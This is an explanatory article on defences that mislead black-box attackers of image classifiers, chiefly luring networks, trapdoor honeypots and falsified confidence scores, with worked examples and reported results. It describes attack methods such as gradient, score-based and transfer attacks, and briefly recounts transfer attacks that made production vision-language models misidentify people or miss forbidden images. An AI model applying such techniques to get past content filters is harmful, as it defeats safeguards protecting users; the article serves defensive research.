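# Defences that mislead black-box attackers instead of blocking them

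## How black-box attacks find their direction, and where a defender can mislead them

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a label to an input, such as a photograph. Small, deliberate changes to the input can make the label wrong even when a person cannot see them. Most defences try to recognise altered inputs or make the model harder to fool. A smaller group misleads the attacker with false information about which changes would fool the model, so that the attacker tries changes that do not work. These defences are mainly for use against attackers who cannot look inside the model and must rely on indirect clues, which a defender can falsify.

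### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes demonstrations on spam filters as early as 2004 and on deep neural networks in 2013.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured by a stated norm. Many image experiments use the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value in the picture by up to 8 steps. The ℓ2 norm measures the overall size of the change, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels the attacker changed.

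A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute anything from them, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Many real attackers fall in between, such as those who know the architecture but not the parameters, and NIST calls these cases gray-box. A black-box attacker usually also has a query budget, which limits the number of queries they can make to the model. Queries take time and cost money, and a long run of them may look suspicious.

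### Three sources of a direction

A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. Small random changes to these numbers rarely change the label a classifier gives the picture, so the attacker has to know which numbers to raise and which to lower. This pattern of increases and decreases is the direction of the attack.

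With white-box access, calculus supplies the direction. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is, and its gradient gives, for each input number, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. The simplest of the gradient attacks that Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, review is the fast gradient sign method. In its untargeted form it takes a single step:

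$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here x is the original input, y its correct label and f the model. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and clips the result back inside the budget after each one.

**The gradient of a surrogate.** A black-box attacker cannot compute the target's gradient but can compute that of a surrogate, which may be a public model for the same task or a copy the attacker trained on the target's answers. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and submits the result to the target. With a ready-made surrogate, this may need only one query to the target.

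**Changes in the returned scores.** Many services return confidence scores along with the label, because users want to know when to doubt an answer. A score-based attack uses those scores as a guide. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, write the quantity that such attacks try to push down as the margin loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x)$$

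f_k(x) is the logit of class k, its raw score before the model turns scores into probabilities. The margin loss is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. It is positive while the model is right, and the attack has succeeded once it drops below zero. An attacker who sees only probabilities can still compute the margin loss, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits.

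The attack then follows a greedy rule. It makes a small change to its best input so far, x_k, queries the model with the candidate x_q, and keeps the candidate only if the loss fell:

$$x_{k+1} = \begin{cases} x_q & \text{if } \mathcal{L}(f(x_q), y) < \mathcal{L}(f(x_k), y) \\ x_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Two steps with made-up scores show the rule at work on a photograph of a cat:

| Query | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin loss | Outcome |
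|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Starting point |
| Candidate 1 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | Loss fell: keep it |
| Candidate 2 (candidate 1 plus another change) | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Loss rose: go back to candidate 1 |

If a later candidate scores 3.0 for cat and 3.2 for dog, the margin loss is −0.2 and the attack has succeeded without needing a gradient. According to Chen and colleagues, such attacks can halve a model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 100 queries at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Other score-based attacks first estimate the gradient by querying points near the input and comparing the scores.

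The table also shows how a defender could mislead the attacker. Suppose the service had returned 4.1 for cat and 2.4 for dog on candidate 1. The attacker would compute a margin of 1.7, conclude that the change had made things worse, and discard it even though it was working. An ordinary user would still see "cat" as the top label.

**Changes in the returned label.** If the service returns only a label, the attacker cannot tell whether a candidate came closer to success. Label-only (or decision-based) attacks therefore start with a different input that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original picture, rejecting any step that makes the label correct. Each query reveals only which side of the boundary between classes the candidate lies on. Chen and colleagues say these attacks need thousands of queries, compared with dozens for score-based attacks. The gap may have narrowed,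 since NIST describes recent black-box techniques as typically needing fewer than 1,000 queries.

Defenders have the least freedom to alter labels. They can shift scores a little without harming anyone, but users query the model for its label, so giving a legitimate user a false one is an error.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

Transfer attacks work only if different models share weaknesses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives an explanation for these shared weaknesses that some later deception work builds on. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. It considers a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and scales every feature to have mean zero and variance one.

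A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it agrees with the correct label on average over the data distribution D:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still agrees with the label after the attacker has made the worst change δ in the allowed set Δ(x):

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

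A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. As an invented example, suppose that y·f(x) averages 0.3 and that the attacker can lower it by 0.5 on any picture. The worst-case average is then −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong class. If another feature averages 0.8 and the same attack budget lowers it by only 0.1, it still averages 0.7 under attack. Standard training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, so the model learns both kinds of feature.

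To test whether the brittle patterns carry information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they picked a target class, added a small perturbation that made a standard model predict that class, and relabelled the picture to match. A picture that anyone would see as a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. When they chose the target classes at random, the classifier reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. When they gave each original class a fixed target, so that the visible object was always paired with the same wrong label, it still reached 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to classify real photographs.

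On this account, attacks transfer because models trained on similar data learn similar brittle patterns, so a change that reverses such a pattern in one model tends to reverse it in another. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on pictures perturbed against a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from those pictures, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled an ordinarily trained model of that architecture.

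The account does not cover every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues allowed for other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with similar results (62.0% and 33.4%), then measured how many attacks depend on quirks of one model. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and checked how far each successful adversarial example moved the copies' average output. A score of 1 equals the typical difference between clean pictures of the two classes. At ε = 3/255, about 40% of the successful examples scored below 0.10, meaning they hardly affected the copies, compared with 0.2% at 8/255.

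*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether a model can learn good representations from these noise-like patterns alone, as it should be able to if they were as useful as natural image features. This matters less for deception than for the theory, because a defender who wants to stop transfer needs to know that models share weak points, whatever those points are called. The figures at 8/255, a common budget in image experiments, suggest that models normally share them, and that a defender who wants a surrogate with different weak points will have to build the difference in. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2020) try to do that with the luring network in *Luring of Transferable Adversarial Perturbations in the Black-Box Paradigm*.

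How often attacks transfer depends heavily on the pair of models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found strong transfer between close relatives, such as a smaller and a larger version of one architecture, and broader transfer from adversarially trained surrogates. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) warns that a low transfer rate may reflect a badly matched pair rather than a robust target. Any claim that a deceptive defence works therefore needs to be checked against how often the same attack transfers from an honest surrogate of similar build.

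Transfer also works against commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures by running plain PGD on public CLIP models, which match images with text. They then sent the pictures to production vision-language models whose architectures and weights they did not know. In hundreds of attempts to make a model misidentify a person or miss a forbidden image, their success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

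### Two usual responses, and a third

Detection adds a check without changing the model. Some detectors examine single inputs. Feature squeezing, for example, smooths the picture and compares the model's predictions before and after. Stateful detection compares queries with each other, since a score-based attack sends long series of nearly identical pictures.

Adversarial training changes the model itself. During training the defender repeatedly attacks the current model and trains it on the resulting adversarial examples with their correct labels. In symbols, the defender looks for parameters θ that minimise the loss under the worst allowed change:

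$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

This discourages the model from relying on features that a small change can reverse. It takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on unaltered inputs.

Defences that try to block an attack don't give the attacker false information. An adversarially trained model returns its true scores, so an attacker can still follow falling scores towards its remaining weak points. Bernhard and colleagues summarise the alternative as "rather than try to prevent an attack, let's fool the attacker." A deceptive defence lets the attacker search but falsifies the information that guides the search.

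Some older defences, known as gradient masking, hid the model's gradients instead of falsifying them, by making them tiny or impossible to compute. Attackers got round many of these defences by approximating the missing gradient or using attacks that need none. An attacker who receives no usable gradient knows that something is missing. A false gradient or score, however, looks like progress, so the attacker may have no reason to try another method until the finished attack fails.

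The idea comes from network security. A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake server, that a defender sets up for intruders to attack instead of, or before, the real system. A 1976 US federal standard defined "entrapment" as planting apparent flaws in a system, either to detect attempted break-ins or to confuse an intruder about which flaws to exploit. Honeypots are still in ordinary use. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four fake language-model servers for 84 days and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

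The analogy with decoy servers has a limit. Elzer and colleagues point out that a decoy server has no legitimate purpose, so any contact with it is suspicious. A public classifier, however, serves honest users and attackers through the same interface, so a defender who falsifies its signals must still answer honest queries correctly. Bernhard and colleagues make this an explicit design condition, which they call prediction neutrality.

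### Three aims of deception

Deceptive defences differ in what counts as success, and a good result for one aim can be a poor one for another.

A defender may want attacks to fail on the target model even when they fool a decoy. Bernhard and colleagues describe a case where a critical system runs the target out of the attacker's reach, while consumer devices run an altered version, the decoy, which the attacker can query at will. The defence works if the target still labels the attacker's inputs correctly, whether or not anyone notices the attack, so the right measure is the target's accuracy on those inputs.

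A defender may instead want to **make attacks recognisable**. Shan and colleagues, who describe their work as the first honeypot approach to defending neural networks, plant weaknesses called trapdoors in the model. Attacks converge on a trapdoor and fool the classifier, but they also make the model's internal activity resemble the trapdoor's known pattern, which a filter detects. Without the filter, the trapdoors would only make the model easier to attack. The defence should therefore be judged by the share of attacks it catches and the share of legitimate inputs it stops by mistake.

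One defence can serve both aims, which makes it easy to overstate its success. Bernhard and colleagues also consider a defender who runs the target and the altered model side by side and treats disagreement between them as a sign of attack. If the altered model labels the attacker's cat picture "dog" and the target labels it "fox", the attack has fooled the target, but the disagreement reveals it. Their combined score counts an attack as defeated if either the target is right or the two models disagree. That score can never be lower than the target's accuracy alone, and it applies only to deployments that compare the two outputs.

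Finally, a defender may only want to **make attacks need more queries**. Chen and colleagues alter the returned scores so that an attacker using the greedy rule keeps bad candidates and discards good ones. This leaves the model's weak points unchanged, and Chen and colleagues state that their method does not improve worst-case robustness. The defence succeeds if accuracy is still high after a given number of queries, so results have to be reported with that number. It also works only against attackers who follow the scores. An attacker who already has an adversarial example made on a good surrogate may need just one query.

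## How a luring network is built and trained

The luring defence leaves the protected model as it is and puts a second network in front of it. Bernhard and colleagues call the protected model the target model, M, and the added network P. P takes a picture and returns another array of numbers of the same size, which M then classifies as if it were the picture. Together they form the augmented model:

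$$T(x) = M \circ P(x) = M(P(x))$$

The attacker can query T but not M, which runs alone elsewhere. The defender can remove P to recover the original M, with its parameters unchanged.

### Same answers, different reactions

P has to meet two goals. Let x be an ordinary input with correct label y, and x′ an adversarial example that an attacker made to fool T.

- **Prediction neutrality:** T(x) = M(x). Adding P does not change the label of an unaltered input.
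- **Adversarial luring:** T(x′) ≠ M(x′). The two models give different labels to the attacker's input. In the best case M(x′) = y, so the attack does nothing to the target.

Each goal is easy to meet without the other. If P returned every picture unchanged, T and M would be the same model, so every attack on one would work on the other. Having P return noise would make the two models disagree most of the time, including on pictures from honest users.

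The goals are compatible because neutrality depends on what P does to a natural picture, whereas luring depends on how P reacts to small changes in that picture. The chain rule of calculus shows where the reaction comes in. The gradient an attacker would follow on T is

$$\nabla_x\, \ell(T(x), y) = J_P(x)^{\top}\; \nabla_z\, \ell(M(z), y)\Big|_{z = P(x)}$$

J_P(x) is the Jacobian of P, a table of how fast each output number of P changes with each input number. M's own gradient is multiplied by this table before it reaches the attacker. In principle, P could return a photograph unchanged and still change the gradient's direction.

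As an invented example, suppose M recognises the right class of a two-pixel picture by a single feature f. This feature is 2 on the clean picture, and M's answer becomes wrong if f falls below zero. The attacker may move each pixel by one step, and works out on T that the best change is to lower pixel 1 and raise pixel 2.

| Model | Effect on f of raising pixel 1 | Effect on f of raising pixel 2 | f on the clean picture | f after the attack |
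|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | +1 | −2 | 2 | −1 (wrong) |
| M | +2 | +1 | 2 | 1 (right) |

M is no more robust than T here. Lowering both pixels would lower f from 2 to −1 in M but raise it from 2 to 3 in T, so an attacker who can test only T would discard the change.

### Two ways for the attack to miss

Bernhard and colleagues explain the effect with the feature framework of Ilyas and colleagues. Because M does not change, every feature T uses to classify a picture is a useful feature f of M computed on P's output, which they write as f∘P. An attacker who fools T has reversed some non-robust f∘P.

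The same perturbation may then fail on M because f is robust without P in front of it. M's evidence for the correct class survives, so M still gives the right answer, as in the two-pixel example. Alternatively, f may also be non-robust in M, but the perturbation pushes it towards a different class from the one T now predicts. M is then wrong, and the attack fails only in the weaker sense that the models disagree, which helps only a defender who compares their outputs.

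"Robust" has a looser meaning here than in the definition by Ilyas and colleagues, which requires a feature to survive the worst change within the budget. In their conference presentation of *Luring Transferable Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2021) call a feature robust or non-robust for a given perturbation. In the two-pixel example, f is non-robust by the stricter definition, but M still withstands the attack. A luring network only needs T to send the attacker towards perturbations that happen not to reverse M's features, even if other perturbations could.

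A third possibility is that f reverses in M as it does in T. Both models then give the same wrong label, and the defence fails.

### The luring loss

Nothing in this account says how to find such a P. Bernhard and colleagues train it with a loss that acts on the order of the logits. Suppose M predicts class α and ranks class β second. T should also predict α, but the more confident it is in α, the less confident it should be in β. The luring loss turns this into a number:

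$$\mathcal{L}(x, M) = -\lambda\,\big(h^{T}_{\alpha}(x) - h^{T}_{\beta}(x)\big) + \max\big(0,\; h^{T}_{c}(x) - h^{T}_{\alpha}(x)\big)$$

- h^T_k(x) is T's logit for class k on input x.
- α is the class M predicts for x.
- β is the class with M's second-highest logit.
- c is T's strongest competitor to α, the class other than α with the highest logit in T.
- λ > 0 is a weight that the defender chooses.

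α and β are the classes that M ranks first and second, but all the logits in the formula come from T. The first term rewards a wide gap between T's logits for α and β. The second term penalises breaking neutrality. It is zero while α has the highest logit in T, and otherwise equals the difference between the highest logit and α's.

Bernhard and colleagues define c as the class with T's second-highest logit, which is the right class as long as α has the highest. But if T wrongly ranks another class first and α second, c is the same class as α and the penalty disappears. Defining c as the class with the highest logit other than α avoids this and fits the term's stated purpose.

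Suppose M's logits for a picture are (5, 3, 1), so α is class 1 and β is class 2. With λ = 1, different logits from T would give these losses:

| T's logits | First term | Penalty | Loss | T's ranking of the classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4, 1) | −(5 − 4) = −1 | 0 | −1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| (6, 0, 4) | −(6 − 0) = −6 | 0 | −6 | 1, 3, 2 |
| (3, −10, 4) | −(3 + 10) = −13 | 4 − 3 = 1 | −12 | 3, 1, 2 |

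Training favours (6, 0, 4) over (5, 4, 1) because its loss is lower. T still predicts class 1, but its second-highest score is now for class 3, which has the lowest score in M. An attacker who pushes the picture towards T's nearest wrong answer is therefore pushing it towards the class that M is furthest from predicting.

An honest user would hardly notice the difference between M and T. After conversion to probabilities, M's logits give about 87%, 12% and 2% for the three classes, and T's give 88%, 0.2% and 12%. The top label is the same and its probability is nearly the same, but the second choice is different. Prediction neutrality covers only the top label, so a service that shows users its best few guesses would give false information to honest users as well as attackers.

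The last row is worrying because T's answer is wrong, yet the loss is twice as good as for (6, 0, 4). The enormous gap between classes 1 and 2 outweighs a penalty of 1. The loss can therefore reward luring even when it reduces accuracy, and λ determines how much extra gap is needed to offset an error. At λ = 1, one extra point of gap offsets one point by which the correct class trails, while at λ = 0.15 it takes nearly seven.

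Bernhard and colleagues use λ = 1 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. For CIFAR-10 they use 0.15, presumably because its photographs are harder to classify, which leaves less accuracy to lose. The lower value reduces the gain from the trade but doesn't eliminate it. In the example, (6, 0, 4) now scores −0.90 and the wrong answer (3, −10, 4) scores −0.95, which is still slightly better. The two scores would be equal at λ = 1/7, or about 0.143.

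Training doesn't favour wrong answers for their own sake. Logits of (6, −10, 4) would do better than all three rows, with the right label and a gap of 16. The conflict arises when P cannot produce such logits. T's logits are always M's logits for some array of numbers, so P can only produce results that M can already give. The array that most suppresses class 2 may also weaken class 1. P also uses the same parameters for every picture, so a change that widens the gap on many pictures may cause a few to get the wrong label.

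The loss does not require T to order the logits differently from M. If T returned (6, 0, −1), the gap would again be 6 and the loss −6, yet T would rank the classes exactly as M does. The loss only pushes β down, and the order changes if another class stays above it. A change in order is likely with ten classes, but the formula does not guarantee it.

The loss also does not reward a lead over the new second choice. Logits of (6, 0, 5.9) score the same −6 as (6, 0, 4), even though in the first case a tiny change could make T predict class 3. A poorly trained luring network might therefore attract attacks only because it is fragile, so the size of the perturbations needed to fool T is worth measuring.

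### Training P without labels

The defender starts with a finished M and keeps its parameters fixed throughout. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of pictures. They need no labels.
2. Run each picture x through M and note its first and second choices, α and β.
3. Run x through P and the result through M, which gives T's logits.
4. Compute the luring loss from those logits and average it over the batch.
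5. Adjust the parameters of P to lower the loss, leaving M alone, and go on to the next batch.

The method uses M's prediction in place of the correct label y, which makes it practical for someone who has a trained model but lacks the labelled data behind it. It also needs much less computation than adversarial training, since each step requires only M's output on the original picture, T's output, and one ordinary update of P. Because M never changes, the defender can compute its top two predictions once and store them.

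Training P in step 5 requires access to M itself, not just to a service that answers queries, because ordinary gradient training has to carry the error signal back through M to work out how a change in P would alter T's logits. A company could do this for its own model, but a customer who rents access to someone else's could not do it in the same way. Bernhard and colleagues say the method needs access only to the target model's predictions, which is true of the information in the loss, as long as "predictions" includes the ranking of the classes.

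The shipped product contains M, since T is P followed by M, so an attacker who extracts the parameters from a device can remove P and attack M directly. Bernhard and colleagues claim no protection in that case. They leave white-box and gray-box versions to future work and say luring is compatible with existing white-box defences, which a defender could apply to M before training P.

Training does not change M's parameters, so M's accuracy on clean pictures stays the same. Any loss of accuracy occurs in T and affects the honest users of the devices that run it. T learns to copy M's mistakes as well as its correct answers. If M classifies a certain handwritten 9 as a 4, α is "4" for that picture and the penalty pushes T towards the same error. T's accuracy against the true labels is therefore an incomplete test of neutrality, because two models can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different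 pictures. The defender also has to check how often T and M agree.

### Does a new ranking mean new features?

The loss rewards a gap between two logits, but the explanation of luring concerns features, so an argument is needed to connect the two. Bernhard and colleagues reason that if one model ranks β second and another lowers β's logit as its confidence in α rises, the two models must be relying on different concepts. The same perturbation should therefore affect them differently. The first step is the weaker one, and they present it partly as a hypothesis.

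The second step has independent support. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) starts with a thought experiment in which two models learn from separate parts of the input, so an attack made specifically for one cannot work on the other. The paper then examines whether attacks can also fail to transfer when both models receive the whole input. On ordinary data, two models with over 98% accuracy shared many weaknesses, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. On specially constructed data, small perturbations could still fool each model, but the perturbations differed, and fooling both models at once required combining them. Two models can evidently both be vulnerable without attacks transferring between them, as a luring network requires, though the paper leaves open whether this happens on any real dataset.

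*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* found something similar with real learning methods. It compared encoders trained for different objectives, including supervised learning, which uses labels, and contrastive learning, which teaches a model to tell pictures apart without them. Attacks made on encoders trained for one kind of objective transferred poorly to encoders trained for another, so a network's training objective can change which perturbations fool it. The parallel with luring is loose, because T contains an ordinary supervised M and only the part in front of it has an unusual objective.

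Neither result shows that changing the order of the logits changes the features. The closest precedent for that idea comes from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) adds a term to the training loss that makes the networks rank the incorrect classes differently, while all of them can still predict the correct one. The paper argues that this should reduce the transfer of attacks between the networks, because one perturbation is less likely to fool them all if they disagree about which wrong label is closest.

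That reasoning doesn't involve changed features, and it suggests a simpler explanation of luring. Suppose M again has logits (5, 3, 1), and an attack lowers the top logit by 1.1 and raises the runner-up by 1.1. On a surrogate with the same logits as M, the attack produces (3.9, 4.1, 1), and it also fools M if M's logits shift in the same way. On the luring model T, with logits (6, 0, 4), the runner-up is class 3, so the attack produces (4.9, 0, 5.1) and fools T. The same shifts in M give (3.9, 3, 2.1), and M still answers correctly. The perturbation shifts both models' logits identically, and the attack fails on M only because it raises class 3 instead of M's runner-up, class 2.

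If P has changed only how T ranks the classes, an attacker can ignore T's second choice and craft perturbations towards each of the other classes in turn. One of these classes will be M's runner-up, and the perturbation towards it should transfer. If P has also changed how T reacts to individual pixels, even that perturbation may fail. Attacking T with β as the target would directly distinguish the two explanations.

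### What the comparisons show

Any network placed in front of M might reduce transfer somewhat, just by making T a different model. Bernhard and colleagues therefore built three other augmented models for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, to separate the effect of the luring loss from that of the extra layers.

| Baseline | How they trained it | Possible cause it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | Retrained P and M together as one classifier, with the usual cross-entropy loss | A larger network |
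| Auto | Trained P separately as an auto-encoder, which learns to reproduce its input | Passing the picture through a reconstruction |
| C_E | Trained P so that T's confidence scores imitate M's | Training P to copy M, without the luring term |

C_E is the most informative of these. Like the luring network, it learns from M's output, but it is trained to match M's scores, whereas the luring loss makes the scores for β diverge. Any difference between C_E and the luring network is therefore most likely due to the loss.

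They then attacked each augmented model T, tried the resulting adversarial examples on the target M, and measured the outcome in two ways. The disagreement rate is the share of successful attacks on T for which M and T give different labels. The inefficient adversarial examples rate is the share that M still labels correctly. The second rate cannot exceed the first, because T mislabels all these inputs, so M disagrees with T whenever M is correct.

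In the hardest setting reported for SVHN, with attacks tuned for transfer and ε = 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, every augmented model was wrong on almost every attacked picture. With the luring network, M disagreed with T on 67% of these pictures and was right on 48%. With C_E the figures were 13% and 6%, and Stack and Auto did even worse.

An attack can miss in two ways, and subtracting one rate from the other separates them. With the luring network, M still classified 48% of the pictures correctly and gave a different wrong label from T on another 19%. Both models gave the same wrong label on the remaining 33%. Different wrong labels, the weaker kind of miss, therefore account for a bit more than a quarter of the disagreement.

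A fragile T could produce a similar pattern. If tiny perturbations were enough to fool it, many would be too small to affect M, and their failure against M would not be due to the luring loss turning them in a harmless direction. Bernhard and colleagues measured the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distortion needed to fool T and found it unchanged. The SVHN results also don't show that T is consistently easier to fool. At ε = 0.03, the luring model kept 11% accuracy under the transfer-tuned attacks, compared with 1% to 4% for the baselines, but 0% under a different attack that left the baselines with 6% to 10%. The lack of a reward for a lead over the new runner-up seems to have done little harm in practice.

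The most direct evidence about direction comes from Bernhard and colleagues' count of the pixels that have opposite effects on M and T. A change to one of these pixels that pushes one model towards an error pushes the other away from it, as with pixel 2 in the two-pixel example. In every class, the count was higher for the luring network than for the baselines on over 80% of the images.

Such pixels matter because many attacks use only the sign of each gradient value. If g_i is the gradient of M's loss for pixel i, and the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises T's loss, the effect on M is approximately

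$$\Delta \ell_M \approx \varepsilon \Big( \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{same sign}} |g_i| \;-\; \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{opposite sign}} |g_i| \Big)$$

Each pixel with an opposite effect cancels some of the damage done by the others. If the total damage and the total cancellation are equal, the attack uses its whole budget and, to a first approximation, leaves M's loss unchanged. The count of these pixels alone does not show how close the luring network comes to this, because some pixels affect the loss much more than others. The count also describes the image before the attack, and an attack with many steps soon moves away from that image.

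Opposite effects are good evidence that the luring loss changes the attacker's direction, but they do not settle whether it changes the features. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient compares the correct class with every wrong class and weights each comparison by the probability the model gives to that wrong class:

$$\nabla_x\, \ell = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k(x)\,\big(\nabla_x h_k(x) - \nabla_x h_y(x)\big)$$

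In the worked example, M gives class 2 a probability of 12% and class 3 only 2%, so its gradient mostly reflects what would turn class 1 into class 2. T gives them 0.2% and 12%, so its gradient mostly reflects what would turn class 1 into class 3. Some pixels could easily have opposite effects on those two changes even if both models used the same features. Comparing the gradients of each class's logit separately, without the probabilities, would remove this ambiguity. Until someone does that, the changed ranking is enough to explain at least part of the luring effect, and the claim that T relies on different features remains a plausible hypothesis.

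## How much protection a luring network gives

A defender needs to know how many attacks made on T still fool M, and how much the extra network degrades the service for honest users. The defender can use a luring network without knowing whether the network changes the features T relies on or only the ranking of the classes.

### Two deployments and two scores

In the first deployment Bernhard and colleagues consider, only T is public, so an attacker has to finish the attack on T and then send it to M without testing it there first.

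Companies already release pairs of models like this, sometimes with nothing to stop attacks from transferring. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested Amazon's SageMaker Edge, which provides a large model for the server and an efficient version for devices. The two models were functionally identical, and attacks that used the device model fooled the server model almost every time.

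For this deployment, Bernhard and colleagues measure AC_M, the share of adversarial examples made on T that M still labels correctly. With N attacked pictures x′ᵢ whose correct labels are yᵢ,

$$AC_M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[M(x'_i) = y_i\big]$$

where **1**[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

In the second deployment, one system runs both models, returns an answer if their labels match, and flags the picture if they differ. The score here is the detection adversarial accuracy, or DAC:

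$$DAC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[M(x'_i) = y_i \;\text{ or }\; M(x'_i) \neq T(x'_i)\big]$$

An attack lowers the DAC only if both models give the same wrong label. This makes the DAC a suitable measure when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer accepted, such as a banned picture passing as harmless. It overstates the protection when the attacker only wants to stop the system from working. Someone who alters a road sign so that a car's camera flags it instead of reading it may have achieved enough, but this does not lower the DAC.

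### The attacks

Bernhard and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified pictures per test, so accuracy starts at about 100% and each figure below is roughly the share of pictures still classified correctly after the attack. They used three kinds of attack on T.

SPSA estimates T's gradient from its logits. It adds a random pattern of small increases and decreases to the picture, subtracts the same pattern from the original picture, and compares the two losses. Averaging over many patterns gives an approximate gradient.

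ECO is a score-based attack that uses no gradient. It shifts blocks of pixels up or down by the full perturbation budget, keeps the combination that worsens the score most, and then splits the blocks into smaller ones. Its limit was 20,000 queries.

The last kind, labelled MIM-W, is the best result from several gradient attacks designed to transfer well. The name comes from the momentum iterative method, which accumulates gradients so that the attack follows directions that stay useful across steps. These attacks use T's exact gradient, which a black-box attacker would not have. Bernhard and colleagues included them as a stricter test and to anticipate better gradient-free attacks.

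### Results on house numbers

The SVHN results are the most complete. C_E, the baseline whose added network was trained to imitate M's scores, outperformed the other two baselines in every row.

| Attack | ε | AC_M with C_E | AC_M with luring | DAC with luring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 0.03 | 67% | 96% | 97% |
| SPSA | 0.06 | 37% | 96% | 96% |
| SPSA | 0.08 | 23% | 94% | 96% |
| ECO | 0.03 | 66% | 97% | 98% |
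| ECO | 0.06 | 35% | 86% | 88% |
| ECO | 0.08 | 29% | 84% | 86% |
| MIM-W | 0.03 | 41% | 81% | 87% |
| MIM-W | 0.06 | 10% | 58% | 71% |
| MIM-W | 0.08 | 6% | 48% | 67% |

Luring is impressive against the two gradient-free attacks, which are the closest to what a real black-box attacker could run. M's accuracy never fell below 84% against either of them. SPSA at ε = 0.08 fooled T on every picture but M on only 6%, so an attacker who judged progress by T alone would have been badly misled.

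MIM-W did much better than SPSA against M, although it was no more successful at fooling T, probably because it was designed to avoid perturbations that suit only one model. The same happened with C_E, where accuracy fell from 23% under SPSA to 6% under MIM-W. An attacker with a good estimate of T's gradient could use the same techniques, so 48% is probably the safer figure to plan around.

Comparing the two models (the DAC column) adds at most two points against SPSA and ECO, because M is usually right anyway. Against MIM-W, it adds 6, 13 and 19 points as the budget grows.

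AC_M slightly overstates the protection luring gives, because some attacks fail even on T, and M would probably classify those pictures correctly without luring. With ECO at ε = 0.03, the luring version of T still classified 20% of the pictures correctly. Even if M was right on all of those, it was also right on 77 of every 80 pictures that did fool T, so the correction is small.

### Larger budgets and harder pictures

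SVHN contains only digits. Bernhard and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For ImageNet, M was MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones. The next table gives AC_M under the strongest attacks, with the budgets converted to steps on the 0–255 colour scale.

| Dataset | Budget in colour steps | Baseline | Luring | Gain in points |
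|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (ε = 0.03) | 7.7 | 41% (C_E) | 81% | 40 |
| SVHN (ε = 0.08) | 20.4 | 6% (C_E) | 48% | 42 |
| CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.03) | 7.7 | 24% (Stack) | 30% | 6 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 23% (C_E) | 40% | 17 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 15% (C_E) | 28% | 13 |
| ImageNet | 6 | 8% (C_E) | 18% | 10 |

M's accuracy falls as the budget grows on both SVHN and ImageNet. On SVHN, the gain over the baseline stays at 40 points or more because the baseline's accuracy falls faster than the luring network's. On ImageNet, the gain shrinks from 17 points to 10 when the budget grows by two colour steps, and at 6 steps more than four in five attacks succeed.

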